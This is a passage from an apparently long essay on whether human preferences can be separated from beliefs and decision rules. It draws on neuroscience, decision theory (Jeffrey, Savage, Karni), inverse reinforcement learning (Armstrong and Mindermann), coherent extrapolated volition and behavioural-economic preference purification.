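Berridge's other research suggests that the brain may assign more than one kind of value to even a single reward. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, and Berridge uses these reactions to measure how much the rats like a taste. Rats that have lost almost all the dopamine in the striatum won't eat unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips when they taste sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food without appearing to like it more.

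Berridge calls the pull towards a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of getting it "liking". He and Terry Robinson think that addiction can increase wanting without increasing liking, so someone may crave a drug that she barely enjoys. She would seem to strongly prefer the drug if we measured only her wanting, but might seem almost indifferent to it if we measured only her liking.

This suggests that the brain separates kinds of motivation that we group together as "preferences", but it isn't evidence that the brain mixes preferences with beliefs. It is also a problem for Schroeder, whose theory identifies desires by their effect on learning. Berridge thinks dopamine mainly produces wanting rather than teaching the brain what is rewarding. The salt-deprived rats fit his view, since they wanted the lever before they could learn that salt had become good.

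### A brain-wide expectation

In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration among neuroscientists in several countries, published recordings from more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice, covering 279 areas of the brain. Each mouse saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and earned a drink by turning a wheel to bring the patch to the centre. For long stretches the patch appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time, then the likely side changed without warning. A mouse that kept track of the likely side could guess well even when the patch was too faint to see.

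Activity related to movement appeared almost everywhere in the brain, and responses to the drink were also widespread. In a companion paper, signs of the mouse's expectation about the patch appeared in 20 to 30 per cent of the areas analysed, from early visual areas to areas that control movement.

That expectation is a belief about where the patch will be, rather than a value, because the drink is the same on both sides. So the result is evidence against beliefs having one place in the brain, but it doesn't directly bear on whether values do. The mouse could still have a separable belief. One area could store the estimate and send it to the others, as the thermostat sends its stored 20 to both the display and the heater, and recordings alone wouldn't show which area held the original.

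The companion paper also found that the mice's expectations depended more on which side they had recently chosen than on where the patch had recently been. Their apparent belief about the patch may therefore be partly a tendency to repeat a choice. That possibility supports Goetz's argument more than the number of areas does.

### Where considered preferences might be

Innate drives have the clearest known location, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Learned values seem to depend on connections between memories and the circuits for reward and fear. Areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex help work out what an option is worth when an animal chooses. None of these experiments located a considered preference.

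On Byrnes's account, finding a person's innate drives wouldn't be enough to identify her goals. The hypothalamus doesn't represent debt, so the goal of getting out of debt must also depend on what her cortex has learned. Similarly, a smoker's decision about quitting may depend on what she believes about cancer, a promise to her children and how she wants to see herself, so two people with the same innate drives could reach opposite decisions.

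Some of the human imaging studies that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review come closer to preferences of this kind. In one, people considered imaginary rescues that varied in the number of lives at risk and the chance of success. Activity in the orbitofrontal region tracked how much each option was worth to them. This suggests where the brain combines these considerations when making a choice, but the result would be the same whether a person's concern for strangers was a stored principle, a feeling about the people she imagined or a habit of multiplying lives by probabilities.

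## Whether choices reveal preferences apart from beliefs and decision rules

Nobody has located a considered preference in a brain, so observers usually have to infer a person's preferences from her choices. But her choices also depend on her beliefs and how she makes decisions. Mathematicians have proved that an observer can often explain the same choices equally well with very different preferences, if he also changes the beliefs or decision rule he attributes to her.

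### Fred and the professor

In *Ethics is not geometry*, Goetz imagines interviewing a man called Fred about his preferences and writing down a utility function, which gives a number for how much Fred wants each outcome. He then observes that Fred's choices in various situations consistently depart from the function in one direction. Goetz asks whether this is a bias in Fred's reasoning or a preference he didn't mention in the interview.

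Goetz also tells a story he calls "allegedly true", about a psychology professor who paced as he taught. His students decided to lean forward and look interested when he moved to the left side of the room, and to look bored when he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving the whole lecture from the front left corner. When they asked him why, he was surprised, because he hadn't noticed. Goetz thinks there is no right answer to whether the professor had a bias towards the left, a preference for attentive students, or a preference that became a bias when he kept standing there the next semester.

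That seems true of what the students saw during the semester, but they could have learned more from a test like the devaluation experiments on rats. They could tell the professor that they had been faking their interest, which would make it worthless to him. If he still drifted to the left corner whenever he stopped thinking about where he was standing, he would have a habit that no longer served his wish for an attentive class.

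Goetz thinks that some supposed biases are ways of getting what people want. He suggests that happiness follows improvements in how well off we are, so people who pursue it choose lives that get better rather than lives that are good throughout. Suppose Fred can take a job that is worth 6 to him every year, or one that is worth 2, 4 and 6 in the first three years and 8 in every later year. The steady job is worth more over four years (24 against 20), but the improving job is worth more over eight (52 against 48). If Fred takes the improving job, an observer will call his choice a bias if she thinks he cares about the next four years, but sensible if she thinks he cares about the next eight.

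### One ranking, many beliefs and desires

An observer can sometimes infer beliefs from bets. If Nora would rather win a prize on heads than on tails, and the prize is worth the same to her either way, she presumably thinks heads is more likely. The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice on this idea in 1954. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later proposed a theory that makes fewer assumptions, but in which preferences determine beliefs less precisely.

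In Jeffrey's theory, a person ranks propositions by how much she wants them to be true. Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A). Most propositions can be true in several ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that the desirability of A is the average over those ways, weighted by their probabilities. If A can be true in two ways, A₁ and A₂, that exclude each other, then

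V(A) = V(A₁) × P(A₁ | A) + V(A₂) × P(A₂ | A).

*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) gives the example of a refreshing swim with friends. How much someone wants to swim depends on how likely she thinks she is to get cramp, and how bad cramp would be depends on how likely she thinks she would then be to drown. The mathematical version of Bolker-Jeffrey theory assumes that every proposition divides further in this way, so it contains no basic outcomes that a person wants to a degree that doesn't depend on her beliefs.

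In the 1960s the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that any ranking that meets certain conditions has a P and a V that fit it. He also proved that most such rankings have many. Given one pair, we can get another that fits equally well by choosing four numbers a, b, c and d:

P′ = P × (cV + d)

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

The four numbers have to meet three conditions. The difference ad − bc must be positive, or the new desirabilities would not keep the original ranking. For a proposition that is certain to be true, cV + d must equal 1, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. And cV + d must be positive for every proposition, because a probability can't be negative.

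Suppose Nora thinks rain and sun are equally likely tomorrow, and assigns them desirabilities of −1 and 1. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. The probability of rain becomes 0.5 × (−0.5 + 1) = 0.25, and its desirability becomes −1 / 0.5 = −2. Sun gets a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 0.67. So Nora may think rain is as likely as sun, or she may think rain is less likely but dislike it more.

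We can add an umbrella to the example to check that the two descriptions agree about a decision. On the first description, Nora is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it, whatever the weather.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, no umbrella | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Sun | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Sun, with umbrella | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| She takes the umbrella | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
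| She leaves the umbrella | 0.50 | −0.2 | 0.45 | −0.22 |
| Rain, with umbrella | 0.25 | −0.4 | 0.20 | −0.5 |
| Rain | 0.50 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Rain, no umbrella | 0.25 | −1.6 | 0.05 | −8 |

Under both descriptions, she ranks the eight propositions in the same order and prefers to take the umbrella, so her ranking gives an observer no reason to choose one description over the other.

The descriptions even disagree about whether sun is more likely than rain. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory* that some such disagreement is unavoidable. In a theory like Jeffrey's, with infinitely many propositions, two different probability functions must disagree about the relative likelihood of at least one pair of propositions.

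The second description also implies, oddly, that Nora regards taking the umbrella as a sign of rain, since it puts the chance of rain at 36 per cent if she takes it (0.20 / 0.55) but 11 per cent if she leaves it (0.05 / 0.45). Under the first description, she thinks the two are unrelated. We could ask her which is right, but then we would be relying on what she says about her beliefs as well as on her preferences.

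The philosopher James Joyce similarly recommends adding conditions on which propositions a person finds more likely than others, which is enough to make P unique. He sees no reason to expect preferences alone to determine beliefs, so he doesn't think it a fault in Jeffrey's theory that they don't. Richard Bradley instead gets a unique answer by having people rank conditional propositions too, such as "if it rains, the match will be cancelled".

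### When the answer is unique

Probabilities must stay positive, which limits how far the two descriptions can differ. In Nora's case d must be 1, because a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0. Her desirabilities run from −1.6 to 1.2, so c must lie between about −0.83 and 0.63. Her probability of rain could then be anything between about 19 and 92 per cent.

If Nora's ranking also included propositions with desirabilities of −100 and 100, c would have to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and her probability of rain between 49.5 and 50.5 per cent. If her desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, c would have to be 0, and only one set of probabilities would fit her ranking.

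This exception may not help an observer much. Broome points out that nobody has given an intuitive account of what makes a ranking unlimited in this sense. Desirabilities that are unlimited in only one direction aren't enough, because a suitable choice of a, b, c and d makes them limited. An observer who sees only finitely many choices also can't establish that the desirabilities have no limit.

Savage gets a unique answer partly by assuming that people have many more preferences. In his theory, Nora must rank every way of attaching outcomes to events, including "sun tomorrow if this coin lands heads, rain if it lands tails". As Broome notes, a coin toss can't determine the weather, so nobody could offer her this gamble, and an observer would have to ask her to imagine it.

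Savage also assumes state-independent utility, meaning that an outcome is worth the same whatever else is true. But lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one. A defender of Savage can redescribe the outcome as "lemonade in hot weather". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage's theory then requires people to rank acts that produce "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold.

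Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) objects that state-independent utility is only a convention, because no choice could show it to be false. Suppose Nora doesn't mind whether she wins £10 if it rains or £10 if it stays dry. She may think rain and dry weather are equally likely and value the money the same in both. Or she may think the chance of rain is 75 per cent, but value the money a third as much if it rains, because the funfair where she would spend it closes in the rain. The rainy bet is then worth 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.25, and the dry bet is worth 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.

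Karni gives a general way to construct such alternatives. It multiplies the probability of each state s by any positive number γ(s), rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and divides the utility of every outcome in s by γ(s). The expected utility of every bet changes by the same factor, so every choice stays the same. In Nora's case, γ is 3 for rain and 1 for dry weather.

An insurer who chooses the wrong pair might predict a customer's present choices correctly but be wrong about what she will choose after a medical test. He could then offer her a new policy that she accepts but that gives her no reason to take the precautions he expects.

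Karni gets a unique answer by considering a wider range of choices, including choices among plans such as "if the blood test shows high cholesterol, go on a diet and buy this policy". A person's choices among these plans can reveal which bets would compensate her exactly for what happens to her, for example by paying enough after a heart attack to leave her as well off as if she had stayed healthy. But Karni has to assume that how strongly she cares about different sums of money in a given state of health doesn't depend on what she has done or learned.

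### Why separate beliefs from values at all?

In 2009, Vladimir Nesov showed that two probability functions can represent a ranking just as well as a probability function and a utility function can. Wei Dai responded in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009), asking why people divide their preferences into beliefs and values if so many divisions are possible.

Adding 2 to each of Nora's desirabilities gives 1 for rain and 3 for sun, without changing her ranking. Multiplying these by her probabilities and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 gives 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for sun. Dividing each of these numbers by her probability for the same proposition (0.25 / 0.5 for rain, 0.75 / 0.5 for sun) recovers the ranking. Both sets of numbers behave like probabilities, and Nesov showed that they can be mixed until it is no longer clear which represents beliefs.

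Dai raised the possibility that the familiar division is an accident of human evolution, though he didn't claim that this was likely. He was also puzzled that human preferences fit expected utility theory as well as they do. The theory requires that what someone prefers in one outcome of a coin toss doesn't depend on what they would get in the other. Suppose Nora will get one piece of fruit, and the toss may decide which. If she dislikes suspense, she may want an apple on heads when tails also brings an apple, but an orange on heads when tails brings an orange. No pair of utilities for apples and oranges can represent these preferences. Someone who wants a Nintendo game only if she also has a Nintendo console doesn't break the rule, because she would have both in the same outcome.

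The discussion under the post contains two tentative answers. The first is that the usual division saves work. When Nora learns something new, she has to revise her probabilities but not the utility of each fully described possibility, whereas with two probability functions she would have to revise both. But P′ and V′ would save her just as much work, so this doesn't explain why she has one probability and utility pair rather than another. The second answer explains this better. People who share the same starting beliefs can tell one another their conclusions without repeating all their evidence, so evolution may have favoured brains that put as many of their differences as possible into values.

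If evolution separated beliefs and preferences from decision rules, that separation is a fact about human brains, even though choices alone don't reveal it. Similarly, Anderson's mimics store information differently, but their identical responses don't reveal the difference. The experiment with salt-deprived rats gave better evidence of how an animal's brain separates these functions than a single ranking of its options could.

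### Preferences written as probabilities

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, mixes belief and preference in its account of the brain. It is one of the predictive processing theories, which hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its prediction errors. The modeller represents what an agent wants as probabilities of what it will sense. An agent that wants to be warm might assign 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. Each sensation's value is the logarithm of its probability, so feeling warm is worth about 2.2 more than feeling cold (ln 0.9 − ln 0.1).

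Writing a preference as a probability doesn't make it a belief. A modeller can turn any short list of utilities into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total. Many computer models of active inference also store the preferred probabilities separately from the probabilities of what the agent expects to happen, so a researcher can change either set without changing the other.

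Junker (2025), in *How We Think*, distinguishes two versions of predictive processing, one that reduces beliefs and desires to a single kind of state and one that reintroduces a distinction between them. He thinks theorists must choose between having fewer kinds of state and giving a complete explanation of action. For example, if a hungry woman's brain predicts that she is about to eat and she then opens an empty fridge, it could correct the error by dropping the prediction or by sending her to the shop. We expect her to drop the prediction if it is a belief and to act on it if it is a desire. If there is only one kind of state, something else has to determine which she does.

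### Fred goes to lunch

An observer who knows everything a person believes still has to separate what she wants from how she decides. Computer scientists face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. The program usually assumes that she chooses the best action, perhaps with some random mistakes.

Suppose Fred says he prefers fruit to cake, but in the canteen he always takes whichever is at eye level, which is cake on 90 days out of 100. Researchers often assume that people choose each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. A program that used this assumption and ignored the shelves would estimate that Fred values cake more than fruit by ln 9, or about 2.2. The estimate would become more certain with more data, because the program treats his mistakes as random when they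 are systematic.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how people decide. Their observer knows a person's policy π perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and has to find a planner p and a reward function R such that π = p(R). At least four such pairs work for Fred's lunches.

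| Description of Fred | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for taking the item at eye level, 0 for the other | Takes the item with the highest reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for taking the item at eye level, 0 for the other | Takes the item with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Takes the item at eye level, whatever the rewards |
| Biased | 1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Takes the best item it notices, but notices only the one at eye level |

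Most people would find the last description the most sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate, because each can be constructed mechanically from any policy. An observer can't rule out any other reward function either, because a planner that ignores Fred's reward function and takes the item at eye level will produce the same lunches whatever that function is.

Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. If we double every reward, the person still wants the same things in the same order. If several rewards fit because we have watched a rational person in only a few situations, we can watch her in more. But more watching won't help with Fred, because the observer already knows what he would do in every situation. This is a precise version of Goetz's earlier claim that combining information from different behaviours can't solve the problem because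 the necessary information is missing.

Because of this ambiguity, someone who tried to help Fred could go badly wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and his colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some possible reward function. If the worst combination of plan and reward function would lose Fred 100 points, then any plan would lose him at least 50 under some reward function.

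This is also a problem for Goetz's own answer, which is that the only preferences we can determine unambiguously are the ones people implement. That amounts to choosing the first row of the table, where Fred wants whatever he takes. On the same reading, a beginner who loses at chess wanted to lose. Goetz recognizes the problem in a related principle, which he says "in effect defines our present selves as optimal". Choices determine only the policy, and treating the policy as the preference is a further decision by the observer.

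### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They proved that the three degenerate pairs are always about as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the policy. Applying p to R produces π, so a program for π needs to be only slightly longer than the program for the pair.
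2. A few more lines turn π into a degenerate pair. For example, they can give a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and add a planner that picks the highest reward.
3. The degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.

Suppose the simplest pair takes a million bits, applying the planner takes 100 more, and building the degenerate pair takes 500 more. The degenerate pair then needs at most 1,000,600 bits, so a preference for simplicity will hardly distinguish the two pairs.

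The same method can also describe Fred as having the opposite preferences. The new description reverses the sign of every reward in the biased one, so that he wants to avoid fruit, and has the planner reverse the signs again before it chooses. It predicts the same lunches, and its program is only a few symbols longer.

The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible description of Fred is a single symbol and every other description is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which simple operations, such as changing a sign or picking the largest number, have short programs, as they do in ordinary programming languages.

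They also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They point to an experiment by Dan Ariely and his colleagues, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a shopper's planner would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known gambling problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

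The conjecture matters less than it seems. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its opposite would be almost as simple.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we also count how long a program takes to run, a programmer can write the degenerate pairs to run almost as fast as the policy itself. If we require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, the programmer can meet this requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the fully rational pair in the rest.

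### Alice's call

An observer who could read the program that makes the decisions might do better. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the five shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven. This gives her three kings and two tens, so of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, only the other two tens would beat her. But Bob has been playing very confidently.

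Alice calls, so she and Bob will compare hands and the winner will take the money. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, which she expects him to do because he seems confident. In this hand the two aims are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. The observer now learns that she is running one of two programs.

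| | Estimates her chance of winning from | Calls if the chance is |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | Her cards and the shared cards | Above 0.5 |
| Program 2 | Bob's behaviour | Below 0.5 |

If Alice is running the first program, she seems to want the money, and if she is running the second, she seems to want Bob to win. But an observer can infer this from the program only if they already know what its symbols mean. If the number that the second program compares with 0.5 is Bob's chance of winning, then Alice calls when she expects to beat him, and she wants the money after all.

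A neuroscientist would have to discover by experiment what the neurons in a brain represent. Suppose she found activity in Alice's brain that rose when Alice was dealt better cards and fell when the shared cards favoured Bob. If reducing that activity made Alice fold, Alice probably wants the money, but if it made her keener to call, she probably wants Bob to win.

Armstrong and Mindermann could treat the experiment as one more situation and construct a degenerate pair that fits what Alice does in it. But that pair would describe only her behaviour, and the neuroscientist was trying to find out which part of her brain estimates her chances. Their theorem therefore limits what can be inferred about preferences from behaviour, but it doesn't show that a brain has no separate parts for preferences and planning.

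### Choosing what to assume

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from watching behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. An engineer could try to discover the assumptions and build them into a program.

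People agree less in the cases where an observer most needs help. Almost everyone would say the beginner at chess didn't want to lose. But Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite this as evidence that such judgements depend partly on culture. Two people from different cultures might understand Fred's situation perfectly and still disagree about whether he was making a mistake.

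Some researchers suggest that many biases are good strategies for a brain with limited time and energy in the environment where it evolved. If so, an observer could work out the planner by asking what would have served our ancestors best. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this assumes people roughly aim to maximize their evolutionary fitness, which they don't. Contraception, which Goetz discusses, is a counterexample.

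Another approach is to assume that someone has a particular kind of bias and estimate its strength together with his preferences. Owain Evans and his colleagues did this in 2015 for several biases, including a tendency to overvalue whatever is close at hand. Suppose a man divides the value of each lunch by one plus the number of minutes it takes to reach it. Lunch at a café is worth 13 to him and a doughnut is worth 8. The café is four minutes from his home, and the doughnut shop is three minutes away on the same road. When he is at home, the café is worth 13 / 5 = 2.6 and the doughnut 8 / 4 = 2, so he sets off for the café. When he reaches the doughnut shop, the café is still a minute away and worth 13 / 2 = 6.5, while the doughnut is worth 8, so he goes in.

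If he knows this about himself, he may take a five-minute route that avoids the shop. At home, he values lunch by that route at 13/6, or about 2.2, still more than the doughnut. The detour is strong evidence that he prefers the café and expects to be tempted, since he would otherwise have no reason to walk further. But the observer reached this conclusion by assuming a particular form for the man's planner. Someone who assumed that people always choose rationally could say that he enjoys the longer walk.

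A program could instead learn the planner from data, starting by assuming that people are nearly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann thought an early attempt promising. In 2019, Rohin Shah and his colleagues found that learning the planner sometimes led to better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias for the person. But their program could learn only an approximate planner, and the approximation reduced accuracy more than the learning improved it.

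An observer may not need to identify a single reward function. In 2023 Joar Skalse and his colleagues worked out which rewards remain possible given various kinds of data and an assumption about the planner, and when the remaining uncertainty doesn't matter. In Fred's canteen, for example, putting fruit at eye level is better for him on the biased description and makes no difference to his reward on the other three. The manager can therefore move the fruit without deciding which of the four descriptions is right, as long as she rejects the possibility that Fred wants to avoid fruit and has a planner that reverses his wishes.

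This won't work if the remaining possibilities recommend different actions. In 2024 Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied agents who undervalue the future as the man on his way to lunch does. They found that even an observer who knows how such an agent treats delays generally can't identify the best policy for it from its behaviour.

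## What follows for attempts to extract, correct or count preferences

Several projects depend on separating what people prefer from what they believe and how they decide. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an artificial intelligence that acts on what people would want if they knew more. Behavioural economists try to remove mistakes from people's choices and measure what is left. Preference utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, have to know which things have preferences and what those preferences are. If Goetz is right, all these projects assume a separation that doesn't exist in brains.

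### Keeping the goals and replacing the beliefs

Yudkowsky starts with a man who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but he thinks it is in box A, so he asks for box A. Someone who knows where the diamond is and hands him box A hasn't really helped him. Yudkowsky says the man's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

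Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to everyone and to much harder questions. A machine would predict what people would want if they were better informed, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had developed together for longer. It would then act where those predicted wishes agreed.

The boxes are an easy case because the man's belief about the boxes is separate from his wish for a diamond. Yudkowsky also describes a man who decides to murder someone called Steve. The man says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of this man's volition. That requires the machine to discount the hatred and keep the hope, although both are motives and neither is a mistake about the facts.

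In 2007 Ricky Loynd objected, on the blog of the institute that published Yudkowsky's CEV proposal, that most human goals contain layers of belief. He thought that if a machine kept stripping those layers away, it would be left with biological drives that other animals have too. When someone we love dies, we grieve for a person with memories, hopes and beliefs, some of them mistaken, rather than for a combination of drives that a surviving identical twin might share. Loynd concluded that CEV would discard what people value in one another unless somebody drew a clear line between beliefs to replace and beliefs to keep.

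Part of this objection is easy to answer, because a machine that corrects false beliefs can leave true ones alone. A widow, for example, would keep her memories of her husband. But some goals depend on false beliefs. Suppose a man has spent forty years looking after a stranger's grave, thinking it was his grandfather's. If he learned the truth, he might move his flowers to the right grave, or he might find he had become attached to this one. His reaction could depend on who told him and how.

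Roko, a participant who had raised similar problems in the same discussion, returned to them about two and a half years later. He still thought some people's values were too entangled with their delusions to extract. But he now said that everyone has some separation between beliefs and desires, and that in some people the separation is clear enough for a machine to help them.

Vladimir Nesov compared looking for a line between beliefs and desires in a person to asking for the yield strength of a car. Yield strength is the stress at which a material bends permanently, so each steel part has one but the car as a whole doesn't. An engineer can still calculate how the car will crumple from a detailed description of its parts. Nesov suggested that a simple procedure might similarly work out what a person would want from a very detailed description of her. Any precise line between beliefs and desires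 would then be a feature of the procedure rather than of the person.

This answers Loynd's demand for a line inside people, but it makes the choice of procedure more important. Yudkowsky imagines a procedure that replaces a man with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. Nobody would accept that procedure, but two sensible ones could give different answers about the man at the grave, and it isn't clear what would make either answer right.

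Yudkowsky expected some of these difficulties. He uses "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where they conflict. For example, a man's wishes are muddled if he wouldn't want a banana once he had one but would complain if he didn't get one. When there is too much spread and muddle, he says the machine should leave the problem and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

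### Values that include their surroundings

Goetz thinks a better procedure wouldn't solve the problem. He counts an agent's knowledge, algorithms and surroundings as parts of its values, so someone who copies a person's stated values into a new agent that reasons better can't claim that the new agent has the same values as the person.

His argument about the environment uses pairs of cases in which people's intuitions conflict. Strict monogamy makes siblings as closely related to one another as parents are to their children, which may favour the evolution of altruism. Suppose people with monogamous ancestors move somewhere without monogamy or nuclear families and are still kind to strangers. Most of us would call their kindness a value, not a case of mistaking strangers for relatives. Now suppose the world fills up with friendly mechanical snakes. By the same reasoning, fear of snakes is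 a value to preserve, and we should get rid of the friendly snakes.

Goetz concludes that people have no consistent rule for extending values to new surroundings, and that trying to do so "gives an error message". He says the only consistent way to produce something that implements human values is to produce more humans. If there are absolute values, which don't depend on what humans want, he thinks we should use those instead.

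One reader, wuwei, thought an evolved taste, such as a liking for sweet and fatty food, can be a real preference even if a wish to be healthy outweighs it. Goetz answered that a whole network of other values outweighs the taste, and that this network could have settled into a different stable arrangement.

Michael Vassar pointed out that a machine only has to want people to be able to enjoy sugar, not to like sugar itself. Goetz's warning about copying values applies much more to a machine that has human values than to one that serves people who have them, because those people still have their own brains. But their surroundings would change, perhaps a great deal if the machine were powerful.

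Other readers thought that people can learn what is right, and gave the abolition of slavery as an example. Nancy Lebovitz mentioned a British slave-ship captain who began improving his morals by giving up swearing and later became a prominent abolitionist. Another reader thought that diagrams of slave ships had changed people's minds. If so, a procedure for extrapolating the captain's values might have needed such evidence to predict his later views. Goetz would call the captain's change of mind a move from one arrangement of values to another, but the captain presumably thought he had discovered that slavery was wrong.

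### Building preferences instead of finding them

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour can't determine a planner and a reward function, proposed in 2019 to construct a person's preferences from explicit assumptions.

1. Find "partial preferences" in the person's mental models. Each compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor.
2. Bring out more of them with brief hypothetical questions. Long conversations might create preferences that the person didn't have before.
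3. Give each partial preference a weight according to how strongly the person holds it, with less weight for situations far from ordinary life.
4. Group similar preferences, extend them to situations the person hasn't considered, and add them up.
5. Use the person's preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, to adjust the weights.

The result is a single utility function. Armstrong admits that nothing about the universe requires anyone to count these features of mental models as preferences, and he calls doing so a "normative assumption". His method can also deal with some false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone because he wrongly thinks it will make him happy and respected, the method keeps happiness and respect as his preferences and steers him away from the date.

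Some concepts don't extend to new situations. One of Armstrong's examples is "natural", which he would replace with ideas that people associate with it, such as "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting". Suppose Nora likes natural food and gives these a weight of 3 for health, 2 for tradition and 4 for low pollution. If an apple from a nearby orchard is better than a brightly dyed sweet in all three ways, she prefers the apple whatever the weights are. But the weights matter when she chooses between beef and meat grown from cells in a factory. If the two are equally healthy, and the factory meat pollutes less but is less traditional, she prefers the factory meat because she gives low pollution more weight than tradition. If her weight for tradition were 5, she would prefer the beef.

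Wei Dai doubted that standard machine learning could extend preferences in this way. He values positive conscious experiences, but he doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Armstrong agreed that current techniques weren't good enough, but thought the difficulty was linking concepts to the world rather than combining preferences.

Another reader observed that this approach leaves no "actual preferences" for a machine to check its answer against. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising preferences rather than learning them. He relies partly on people's strong general preferences to prevent disasters. If adding up someone's wishes about pain and freedom somehow favoured killing everyone, their strong preference against killing everyone should count heavily against that result.

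In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong applied the method to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and afterwards thought there might be a cleaner way to combine them. Revising the method this way is reasonable, but it means the details of the result depend on the designer's choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether preferences are the right target for AI systems at all.

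### Removing mistakes from choices

Economists have usually assumed that people have stable preferences and are better off when they get what they prefer. But people's choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students received a mug first and then said whether they would sell it for each sum. Their median valuation was $7.12, even though both groups could go home with either a mug or the same sums of money.

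Many behavioural economists treat such differences as mistakes, and try to work out what people would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification". Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who want to "nudge" people towards better choices, say that people make bad decisions they wouldn't have made if they had paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

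Infante and colleagues object that this treats a human being as a rational agent with true preferences inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. They say nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. Their criticism resembles Goetz's complaint about philosophers who treat a person's values as separate from the way she thinks.

They imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria if it is displayed prominently on the counter. They then ask what would happen if he had Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. This improved Joe, whom they call SuperReasoner, would know everything published about cream cake and could resist it if he decided to. But knowledge and willpower don't determine how much he should want it. If seeing the cake makes him want it more, it isn't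 obvious that he has reasoned badly.

Two economists could explain the mug prices differently. One could say that a mug is really worth $3.12 to a typical student, and that fear of losing it multiplies the price by about 2.3. The other could say that it is really worth $7.12, and that students who don't yet own one count only 44 per cent of its value because they fail to imagine having it. Both explanations fit the two medians. Inferring planners and rewards from behaviour is ambiguous in the same way, but neither explanation of the mug prices is absurd.

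Economists can get a definite answer by deciding in advance what counts as a mistake. Han Bleichrodt and his colleagues considered a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about which medical risks he would take. Bleichrodt and his colleagues proposed estimating how much he overweights losses and distorts probabilities, then recalculating his preferences without those effects. This lets the doctor act, but it assumes that the extra weight the patient gives to losses is a bias and not something he cares about.

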